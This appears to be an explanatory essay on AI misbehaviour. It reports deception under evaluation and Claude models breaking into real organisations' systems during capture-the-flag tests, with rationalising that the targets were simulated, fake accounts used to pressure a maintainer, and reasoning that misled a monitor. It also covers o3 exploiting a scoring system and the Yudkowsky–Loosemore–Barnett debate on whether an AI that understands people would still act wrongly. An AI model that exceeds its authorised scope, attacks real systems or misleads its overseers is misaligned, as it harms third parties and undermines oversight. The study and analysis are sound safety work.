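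In the simulated company, suspecting an evaluation made little difference to how often assistants deceived. Among the assistants for the two employees avoiding Bob, 83% of those that suspected an evaluation made false or misleading claims, compared with 74% of those that showed no awareness that the situation was artificial. Most of the gap arose because the DeepSeek models were both more suspicious and more deceptive than average. Taraz and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a large effect but not a modest one. Only ten of these assistants believed they were in a simulation but did not suspect an evaluation, too few to test whether that belief has a different effect.

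In slides from a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs proposes two remedies for models that behave differently in simulation: make the simulation more realistic, or put the models in the real world. The company has done the second at a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where AI systems advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and hired people. If a model there skipped a payment because it thought the customers were simulated, it would be wrong, and real customers would lose money.

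## Why did Claude models treat real companies as part of an exercise?

In 2026 Anthropic found that four Claude models had broken into the computer systems of real organisations during security tests. In their reasoning, the models usually described those organisations as part of the exercise. They may have sincerely believed this, in which case a false instruction had encouraged their mistake. But if they adopted the belief because it let them carry on, more accurate instructions might not have stopped them.

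### Seven runs against real targets

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the test machines were connected to the open internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The prompts also didn't specify which systems a model was allowed to attack. As is standard in such tests, Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

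Anthropic began looking for cases like this after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that this search missed a batch of transcripts. A fourth incident came to light in August while Anthropic was gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

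| Model | Runs | What it took its real target for | What it did | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data and altered records | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Part of a simulated internet | Published a malicious software package and entered a security company's database | The session ran out of time |
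| Internal research model | 1 | A practice target for another competitor | Broke into one company's systems | It recognised a real company |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Part of the exercise | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's details | It reached its limit on text |

The Opus 4.7 row describes the most aggressive of its four runs, which were otherwise much alike.

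In three of the four incidents, the model had first failed with its assigned target. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its target without finding the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do that didn't work. It tried to abandon the task seven more times before the run ended.

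Mythos 5's plan might have been the intended solution, but it required a public software repository, and the one the model reached was real. Fifteen outside systems installed the package it published there. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software for malicious code. The repository removed the package within an hour.

### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

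In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models to behave as intended. The prompts had said there was no internet access, and the models had been asked to attack a target. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence of a real one. The newest of the three models then known to be involved had also stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real. On this account, the models attacked real companies because the misconfiguration led them to believe that the companies were part of the exercise.

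The July post already contained some evidence against this. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the certificates securing its connections and because the date was in 2026. Both the certificates and the date were genuine. The model probably got the year wrong for the same reason that Gemini 3 denied it was 2025.

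By 9 September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its only evidence was what they said. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Biased reasoning means reading evidence selectively to favour an action already under way, and recklessness means continuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. The operational failure is still part of the explanation, since Anthropic thinks the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test machines had been isolated. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they did.

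### The same evidence, one piece at a time

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet at all. It showed separate copies of the model the output of each action from the incident, without the preceding context, and asked whether each output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, the model had clearly labelled three outputs, about 1%, as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and hadn't addressed the question for the other 27%.

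This gap doesn't prove bias by itself. The copies hadn't been told in the prompt that there was no internet access, and anyone who has been told this should need more evidence to conclude the opposite. Suppose the prompt makes the model 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each realistic output is three times as likely to come from the real internet. After one such output, the model should still be 97% sure that it is in a simulation. After five independent ones, it should be 71% sure that the internet is real.

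The outputs weren't independent evidence, because a simulation good enough to imitate one website could probably imitate the next. But Mythos 5 dealt with email providers, payment services and a major software repository, and building convincing copies of them all would take a huge amount of work for one exercise. It never systematically tested whether they were real. It also counted realism as evidence of a good simulation, so no realistic detail could refute its belief that it was in one. When real security scanners installed its package, for example, it took them for scripted characters.

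The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. At around action 70, shortly after it chose its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by around action 1,400, when the model published the package. The model became more certain that it was in a simulation even though it was collecting more evidence that it was on the real internet.

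Its answers also depended on factors unrelated to the evidence. It normally admitted possible harm in 13% of answers, but this rose to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it had admitted possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

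In one of these exchanges, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1 and 2%, or less, although nothing else had happened in between. Suppose capturing the flag in an exercise gains 1 point and attacking a real company loses 100. At 5%, the attack has an expected value of 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 points, and it becomes worthwhile only when the chance falls below about 1%. Mythos 5 continued the attack, whereas an agent reasoning from the evidence to an action would have kept its estimate at 5% and stopped.

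### Stronger evidence, same actions

If Mythos 5 acted because of a false belief, weakening that belief should have changed what it did. Anthropic tested this by resampling, which means rerunning the model from a chosen point in the transcript, and changed the evidence the model saw. One starting point was action 67, when the model was about to commit to publishing the package. Some reruns included extra signs that the internet was real, such as certificate details, and others included signs that it was fake.

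Signs that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of reruns, whichever evidence it saw. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless". Reruns from an earlier point, before the model had done anything harmful, showed the same pattern with higher rates.

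With a blunter statement, the model never published the package by its original route. The researchers added a line to a tool's output saying that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica built for an exercise. In 22% of reruns, the model still looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

These results are compatible if Mythos 5 needed only a little doubt to continue. "This might be real" left room for doubt, while the blunt statement didn't. In that case, whether the victims were real did affect the model's behavior, but it set the standard of proof to suit the task. The blunt statement may also have worked because network tools don't usually announce that a machine isn't part of an exercise, so the model could have read it as a warning from whoever was running the test.

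In another experiment, the researchers inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The message didn't mention whether anything was real. Without this reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had done one turn of its own work since the reminder, in 45% after two turns, and in 40% after three.

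After three turns, the reminder was still in the model's context and as clear as before, but a few steps of the model's own activity had outweighed it. Anthropic calls this momentum, and found the same pattern with Opus 4.7 and the research model. Something similar is probably why Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept treating its Vending-Bench business as closed.

### A model that checked

The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, did investigate whether the internet it could reach was real. After its target disappeared, it wrote roughly 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning about the question and ran tests. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

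Some of the model's evidence suggested a simulation. A well-known public storage location was missing, and some replies seemed to arrive too quickly to have crossed a real network. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence alone, the copies judged 66% of it to be real. During the run, the model had labelled 31% as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous, and had taken no position on the rest. When Anthropic replayed this stretch, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the original mistake wasn't bad luck.

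The model seems to have been inclined to quit when it was allowed to. In one experiment, the researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. When they gave it the same option later, while it was deliberating about the internet, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time. Without that option, even clear evidence that the machines were real had a limited effect. The model left those machines alone but always began searching for other targets that might be simulated, which gave it more chances to mistake a real target for a simulated one. Having an impossible task and no way to quit was probably an important cause of both this incident and the Opus 4.6 incident.

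In July, Anthropic had found it encouraging that this model stopped when it recognised a real company, but the reruns suggest that this was lucky. Starting from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always stopped when they added to its reasoning a statement that the company was real.

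Whether 5.5% is alarming depends on what the model would do next. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If it repeated the same reasoning each time, it might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer.

When asked about its bias, the research model admitted at least some of it in every answer, and in 28% of answers it also changed its conclusion to say that the internet was real. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was much less willing to admit bias. But the question described exactly how the research model's reasoning had been biased, so its admissions may be sycophantic and are weak evidence that it could have noticed the bias on its own.

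### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 thought its target was real. It wrote that it had found a real website and was looking at real users. When Anthropic paused the run and asked whether the company was real, the model said yes 89% of the time and never said no. But 75% of the time it also said it had permission to be there, on the grounds that it could reach the company from the exercise's network and that the company's name matched the fictional target's.

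The researchers tested the two beliefs separately by changing what the model saw.

| Change to the transcript | Acted against the real company | Went beyond reading data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the company's system saying access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

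Evidence about permission made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made none, as one would expect, because the model already believed it was real. By the two-question test used earlier, this looks like misreading rather than specification gaming, since correcting the model's belief mostly corrected its behaviour. The model was wrong about what it was authorised to do, as Cursor's agent was when it used a token that happened to work. However, a banner and a note also tell the model what to do, so some of the effect may have come from the model following a new instruction.

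Opus 4.7 was also careless about checking its authority to act. In reruns of the key moments, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When the researchers asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not cover such a system. It apparently had the knowledge to answer correctly but hadn't used it before deleting a user's account.

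The early version of Opus 4.6 behaved more like Opus 4.7 than like Mythos 5. It never described its environment as simulated. In 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise, and in about 1% it considered that they might belong to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic found this incident last and has studied it less than the others, but considers it no worse.

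### Honest error, momentum or rationalisation?

The case for honest error is strongest at the start of each run. Every prompt contained the same false statement, so a model that believed its instructions would begin by expecting a simulation. Training may have strengthened that expectation. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one when unsure has usually been right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, including one where it paid with a colleague's credit card, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying, correctly, that the website was only simulated.

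Mythos 5 became more certain that it was in a simulation as the evidence against this grew. Honest error doesn't explain that, but the model's repetition of its own claim does, at least in part. At each step it wrote that it was in a simulation, and it then read those statements at the next step. This explanation doesn't require the model to have hidden knowledge or intend to mislead. It also explains why a reminder about scope wore off so quickly.

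Neither explanation accounts well for why the model's answers changed when it thought the operators weren't reading, or why the probability it gave fell when someone pointed out what that probability implied. Both changes look like rationalisation, in which the wish to continue shapes the belief. However, Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and the private notes had only a modest effect on its answers.

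These explanations could all be true of the same run. The false prompt may have led the model to believe the companies were part of an exercise, momentum may have kept it believing this, and it may have rationalised the belief when somebody asked about it directly. A mistake about permission and carelessness explain most of what happened with Opus 4.7, but the honest mistake seems to explain only the beginning of what happened with Mythos 5.

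### What counts as a model's belief

Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity for signs of what they believed. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns that activity into a written description. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated at 234 points in the run, but at 44 of them (19%) the description indicated that the environment was real. Using a second tool, Anthropic found that words expressing uncertainty, such as "probably", were slightly more active inside the model when it wrote that the environment was simulated than in comparable text.

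Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive. The autoencoder's descriptions can include made-up details. When the model was writing out reasons why its environment was simulated, the tool sometimes described it as "building a justification for continuing". That sounds damning, but the tool may only have been describing the text.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) examined a more basic difficulty in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, published before any of these incidents. Calling a statement deceptive requires knowing what the model believed when it made the statement. Researchers often work this out by asking the model in another context, but the belief may not carry over. When Smith et al. told Google's Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim, but this effect disappeared when they told it to pretend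 to be Qwen. They think the first prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself.

The comparison between 79% and 1% shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, and that the context made it read the evidence differently. It can't show that the model in the run secretly knew the truth, because a copy that sees one output and no prompt may have different beliefs from the one that had been working in the exercise for hours.

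Smith and colleagues add that questioning a model is often enough to establish what it believes, if its answers stay consistent when the question is rephrased. If the model is keeping up a lie, though, questioning may fail, and researchers have to see how it behaves when the situation changes. Mythos 5's answers weren't consistent. Anthropic says it generally trusts the models' reasoning and answers more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But resampling seems the better guide to whether a model is sincere, since it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself.

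Role-play complicates this further, because a capture-the-flag exercise begins with a fictional story and a model may write "this is simulated" the way a player refers to the rules of a game. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model playing a character necessarily intends to deceive anyone, but the model can still cause real damage.

### A similar attack without the misconfiguration

A separate incident helps show how much the false prompt mattered. In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 on another capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created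 fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. He refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that the institute couldn't at first tell when the model had understood that its actions were real. The institute's researchers then recreated the exercise in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often called its targets simulated and gave invalid reasons for doing so. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so an honest mistake about reality can't explain those cases. They found similar results in models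 from other developers, though Mythos 5 was the most prone to this behaviour.

When Anthropic replayed this incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the 83% fell to 13% when researchers edited the model's notes beforehand to warn that it might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real. Information about harm therefore had a large effect before the attack began and almost none afterwards, as one would expect from momentum.

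### Are newer models better?

Anthropic built simulated exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. It then counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

In about three-quarters of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but described the people as bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both were real. The two newer models also caused severe harm only after writing that their environment was simulated. The models were right about the simulation, even though their beliefs seem to have shifted to suit their plans. Anthropic's automated tester wrote the human messages, and a model may have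 had good reason to think a machine wrote them. The tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

A model that recognises that it is being tested may also behave better because of it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether the newer models improved through training or through awareness of being evaluated. In replays of the real transcripts, Opus 5 declined to continue every time from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, but hardly ever from the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours.

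Anthropic also scored models for biased reasoning, from 1 (best) to 10, on 12 scenarios run five times each. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, slightly better than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Yet in the simulated exercises, those two older models did severe harm in only 22% and 39% of runs. Biased reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain why Mythos 5 was so much more harmful than they were.

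Part of the cause may be a decision Anthropic made about training Mythos 5. It had trained one version with some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and on those tasks it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released a version trained without them, because it suspected that they made the model lazy and because its staff found that version more usable. Anthropic later took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and trained it on a wider set of such tasks. In that comparison, the copy's biased-reasoning score averaged 2.8 and the released model's averaged 4.1. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. But it hasn't found a single root cause, and milder forms of biased reasoning didn't become more common as training went on.

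Biased reasoning can also mislead whoever supervises the model. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because it concluded from the claims about a simulation that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Reading a model's reasoning usually helps a monitor, but here the reasoning contained the false belief that had accompanied the attack.

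Most of this evidence comes from a few transcripts, and Anthropic analysed only three of the incidents in depth. Language models did much of the grading, and people couldn't check all of it. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, and it says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

Anthropic, which trained the models, also carried out the main investigation of the four incidents. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers had received the same access to internal systems as employees. METR does not appear to have published its findings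 on the incidents by late October 2026.

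## Would a system that understood people still do the wrong thing?

Long before anyone could test a system like Mythos 5, researchers disagreed about whether a capable system could knowingly act against people's wishes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and Nick Bostrom argued that a system could know exactly what its makers meant and still have no reason to do it. Richard Loosemore replied that a system able to reason well could not hold an absurd interpretation of its own goals.

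### The burning building

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. His essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine. For each possible outcome, the user sets the probability that the device will reset time and try again. A man in a wheelchair is outside a burning building, and his mother is trapped inside. The pump doesn't understand English, so he shows it her photograph and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

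Suppose that without the pump, a firefighter would carry her 20 metres away 30% of the time, and a gas main explosion would leave her 100 metres away once in 10,000 times. The pump resets time in 99.999% of cases where she ends up 20 metres away, but in only 1% of cases where she ends up 100 metres away. With the pump running, the explosion is about 33 times as likely as the rescue.

The man could rule out explosions, but then his mother might fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky argues that people never consider plans they would hate, so the request seems much more complete than it is. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

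The pump understands nothing, so the story can't show what a machine that understood people would do. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never meant it to show that. He meant it to show how much information it takes to describe human values, and so how much designers would have to get into a system's goals. He denies ever arguing that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would struggle to understand those values.

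### Knowing without caring

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses machines that understand people but still do the wrong thing. He uses the term "perverse instantiation" for a system achieving its stated goal in a destructive way its makers didn't foresee. An account published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, points out that the result is perverse only to us. In an example from *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, people ask an AI to make them smile. It knows what they meant, but it alters their facial muscles because that achieves the goal it was given.

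Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued in a 2013 essay that designers could not avoid this by telling the system to adopt the right values once it is clever enough to work them out. They would have to build in that instruction while the system was still too simple to understand it, so they would have to define "the right values" themselves. The cleverer system would later follow their definition, including any mistakes in it.

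The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Designers give a system its goal before it understands people well.
2. Human values are complicated, so this goal will probably differ from what the designers want.
3. When the system later learns what they wanted, its predictions improve but its goal stays the same.
4. A system that understands its designers will therefore probably still act on the wrong goal.

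### Loosemore's objection

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacks a similar story, in which a system with the goal of maximising human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. He writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this. He finds it odd to attribute the same proposal to a machine and still call the machine superintelligent.

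He thinks the story relies on a hidden assumption, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Under this doctrine, a system that has reached a conclusion never considers that its own reasoning might have gone wrong. But a capable system would know that its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers told it that the drip plan came from a design error, the story would work only if it answered "I don't care." His argument runs:

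1. A capable system knows that its reasoning and design can contain mistakes.
2. Its makers' objection to the drip is strong evidence of such a mistake.
3. A system that reasons well does not act on a conclusion when it has strong evidence that a mistake produced it.
4. A capable system will therefore drop the plan.

Loosemore goes further and predicts that the system would redesign itself to be safer.

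The two sides disagree about whether a system that learns its goal was a mistake has a reason to change what it does. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore, explains that on Yudkowsky's view the system would listen to the protests and learn that its makers now considered the goal a mistake. It would still carry on, because nobody had programmed it to want what they wanted.

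Suppose the drip scores 100 on the system's written measure of pleasure, and an ordinary pleasant life scores 60. The programmers object, which makes the system 99.9% sure that they meant something else. If its objective is the written measure, the objection doesn't change the scores, so it still chooses the drip. If its objective is whatever the programmers want, and the drip is worth −1,000 to them when they meant something else, the drip's expected value falls to about −999 and the system rejects it.

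A system that maximises a written measure can correctly believe that its makers chose the wrong measure and go on maximising it, so Loosemore hasn't found a contradiction in such a system. His argument does hold for systems whose objective refers to what people want, such as the robot in inverse reward design, which treats a written score as evidence of its designer's intentions. But somebody had to design the robot to do that, which Bensinger thinks is the hard part.

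Loosemore also argues that the drip story assumes a machine that reasons with explicit logical statements and stores its goals in the same form. He contrasts this with "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements settle on a compromise between weak constraints, and goals depend on a great deal of context. He notes that nobody has built a general intelligence of the logical kind, while people are general intelligences of the second kind. Today's language models are closer to his second design because they are neural networks with no written list of goals.

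But people are also a counterexample to his argument. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes a MIRI research agenda's observation that people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for don't start to object to contraception. They understand the process that made them without adopting its purpose. The comparison is imperfect, since natural selection can't object to anything, and developers deliberately train models to follow their instructions.

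The two sides also disagree about "checking code", a part of the program that compares the system's plans with what its programmers say they want. Yudkowsky thought this was a good idea, but warned that a system built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a system that has to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before checking. His objection holds if the system needs approval for every action, but not if it is built to maximise approval, which is the case Yudkowsky warned about. Designers can choose to require approval, but the system still has to recognise which actions need it.

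### What GPT-4 changed

Matthew Barnett accepts that MIRI's researchers never thought a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. But he says they expected difficulty with a separate problem, "value identification", which means producing a function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. A system that understands human values doesn't necessarily give people such a function, because it might lie or say nothing.

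Barnett argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, came close to judging outcomes as well as an ordinary person. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant. He expected later models to roughly reach that level, so developers could use their judgements as a goal. Developers would still have to make a system care about that goal, but Barnett thought MIRI should conclude that alignment was easier than it had expected.

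Some of the historical record supports him. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse has a broom fill a cauldron and the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes, and explained that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. In 2010, Yudkowsky approved of a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI so early that could handle language as well as GPT-3 and GPT-4 do.

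In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that his concern had always been getting values into a system's preferences, which he considers much harder than getting them into its predictions. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be useful if the machine could work, but they don't solve the main problem. Another commenter accepted that Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to understand people, and said the dispute was about what systems would understand before superintelligence.

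The timing affects the first step of the argument for knowing without caring. If a system understands people well while it is still weak enough to control, its designers can use that understanding to set its goal instead of having to define good values themselves. Barnett seems to be right that this is good news, though the designers still have to make the system act on its understanding.

In the same discussion, Soares argued that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does isn't enough to identify goals that are safe for a powerful system to pursue. Suppose an agent's goal is to find plans that a model judges acceptable, and the model wrongly approves one bad plan in 1,000. An agent that considers 10,000 bad plans will find about ten that pass. If it then chooses the approved plan that needs the fewest resources, and bad plans usually need fewer because they ignore harm to others,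 it may well choose one of those ten. A stronger agent considers more plans, so relying on the same model becomes less safe.

Bensinger argued that beliefs should be easier to get right than preferences because reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs. A system that misunderstands chemistry will visibly fail at many tasks, but one that cares about the wrong thing can be as good at chemistry as one that cares about the right thing. A commenter objected that training can punish bad behaviour as reliably as it punishes bad predictions. This is true of behaviour that developers can observe. But a system with a different goal could learn what developers reward and do it for as long as that served its goal, so good behaviour in training doesn't prove what the system cares about.

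In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett considers this possibility for GPT-4. He thinks the simpler explanation is that its good behaviour generalises, as a person's would, though he accepts that this doesn't make smarter-than-human systems easy to align. When he restated his argument about a year after the 2023 post, he emphasised behaviour. He wrote that language models usually do what users intend, whereas many earlier warnings described systems that rigidly pursue a badly specified goal.

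In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a form that depends less on anyone specifying the wrong goal. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the book's concern is that machine learning will produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high reward in training, and that these could lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar situations. This would be goal misgeneralisation on a much larger scale than in the game agent that ran past the coin. The essay argues that the concern has force but is less worrying than Yudkowsky believes, partly because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so human concepts are available to shape their goals.

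### Caring without knowing

Suppose the man outside the burning building has a robot that loves his mother as much as he does. The robot leads her down the back stairs because it believes they are clear, but they are on fire. Better values wouldn't help, because the robot already wants what he wants. Understanding people and the world is necessary for doing the right thing, even if Yudkowsky is right that it isn't sufficient.

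Good motives make a false belief easier to correct. A robot guiding a woman out of a burning building might wrongly believe that the stairs are safe. If it cares whether she survives, it has a reason to check them and to listen when somebody shouts that the stairs are on fire. If it only wants her out of the building, it has less reason to check, because the stairs lead outside even if they are burning.

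But caring also makes some false beliefs more dangerous. If the robot is nearly certain about the stairs, it may ignore the man's shouts because it is acting for her sake, just as the robot in the guitar example would have cancelled the lessons for the owner's benefit. A system's motives can also affect its beliefs, as the biased reasoning in the Claude incidents suggests. In most of the older arguments, knowing and caring are separate parts that designers can get right one at a time. If a model's goal of finishing a task changes how it interprets the evidence, a fault in what it cares about will look like a fault in what it knows.

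### What Anthropic's constitution assumes

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a long document describing the character and behaviour it wants the model to have. Anthropic uses the document in training, and generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules because rules can't anticipate every situation. This approach assumes that Claude can work out what an unfamiliar situation requires, and that training can make it care about doing that. It resembles Loosemore's preferred design, in which many considerations together determine what the system does.

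Anthropic doesn't rely completely on these assumptions. It has a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to attack power grids. It also asks Claude to put support for human oversight above its broader ethical judgement for now, because training could have given Claude bad values or mistaken beliefs without Claude noticing. This priority is useful whether the model's beliefs or its values are at fault, provided the model follows it.

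These protections still depend on how Claude interprets its situation. A ban on attacking power grids may not stop a model that thinks the grid is part of a simulation. Under the constitution, Claude should therefore be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal. Mythos 5 failed to take this kind of care. No written instruction can guarantee such care, because a model has to understand the instruction, recognise when it applies and give it enough weight against finishing the task.

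### Predictions to check

The views lead to different expectations about what should happen as models become more capable.

| View | What should happen as models improve | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing doesn't produce caring (Yudkowsky, Bensinger, Soares) | Models predict objections better but still act against them, especially when they have powerful new options | Very capable models keep doing what people want in unfamiliar, unsupervised situations |
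| Good reasoning corrects bad goals (Loosemore) | Models increasingly drop a plan when they learn that their makers didn't intend it | Better reasoners continue just as often after learning this |
| Good behaviour generalises (Barnett) | Models do what users intend on longer and less familiar tasks | The gap between what models say users want and what they do grows |
| False beliefs cause much of the harm | Better information prevents much of the harm | Models with accurate information do just as much harm |

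Researchers could test these predictions by recording whether a model expects its user to approve of each action. Suppose a model carries out 1,000 tasks and the user objects to 60 of its actions. In 40 of those cases the model expected approval, and in the other 20 it expected an objection and went ahead. Better understanding should reduce the 40 misjudgments. If the next model misjudges the user only 5 times but still goes ahead 20 times when it expects an objection, that supports Yudkowsky's side. If the 20 also falls to 2, that supports Barnett. It supports Loosemore too if the improvement comes from models dropping plans once they learn of an objection.

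Asking a model about approval just before it acts could change what it does, as the reminder about scope did with Mythos 5. The researchers would have to ask the question in only some runs and compare how often the user objected with and without it. They would also need tasks that the model couldn't distinguish from real use.

OpenAI's o3 already provides examples of the second kind of case, because it planned to exploit a scoring system and later said the user wouldn't have wanted this. That behavior is hard to reconcile with Loosemore's prediction, unless o3 wasn't a good enough reasoner. If such cases were rare in today's models, that would be weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, because his warning is mainly about systems with far more options. For example, the Outcome Pump might have produced a firefighter if the building had had no gas main.
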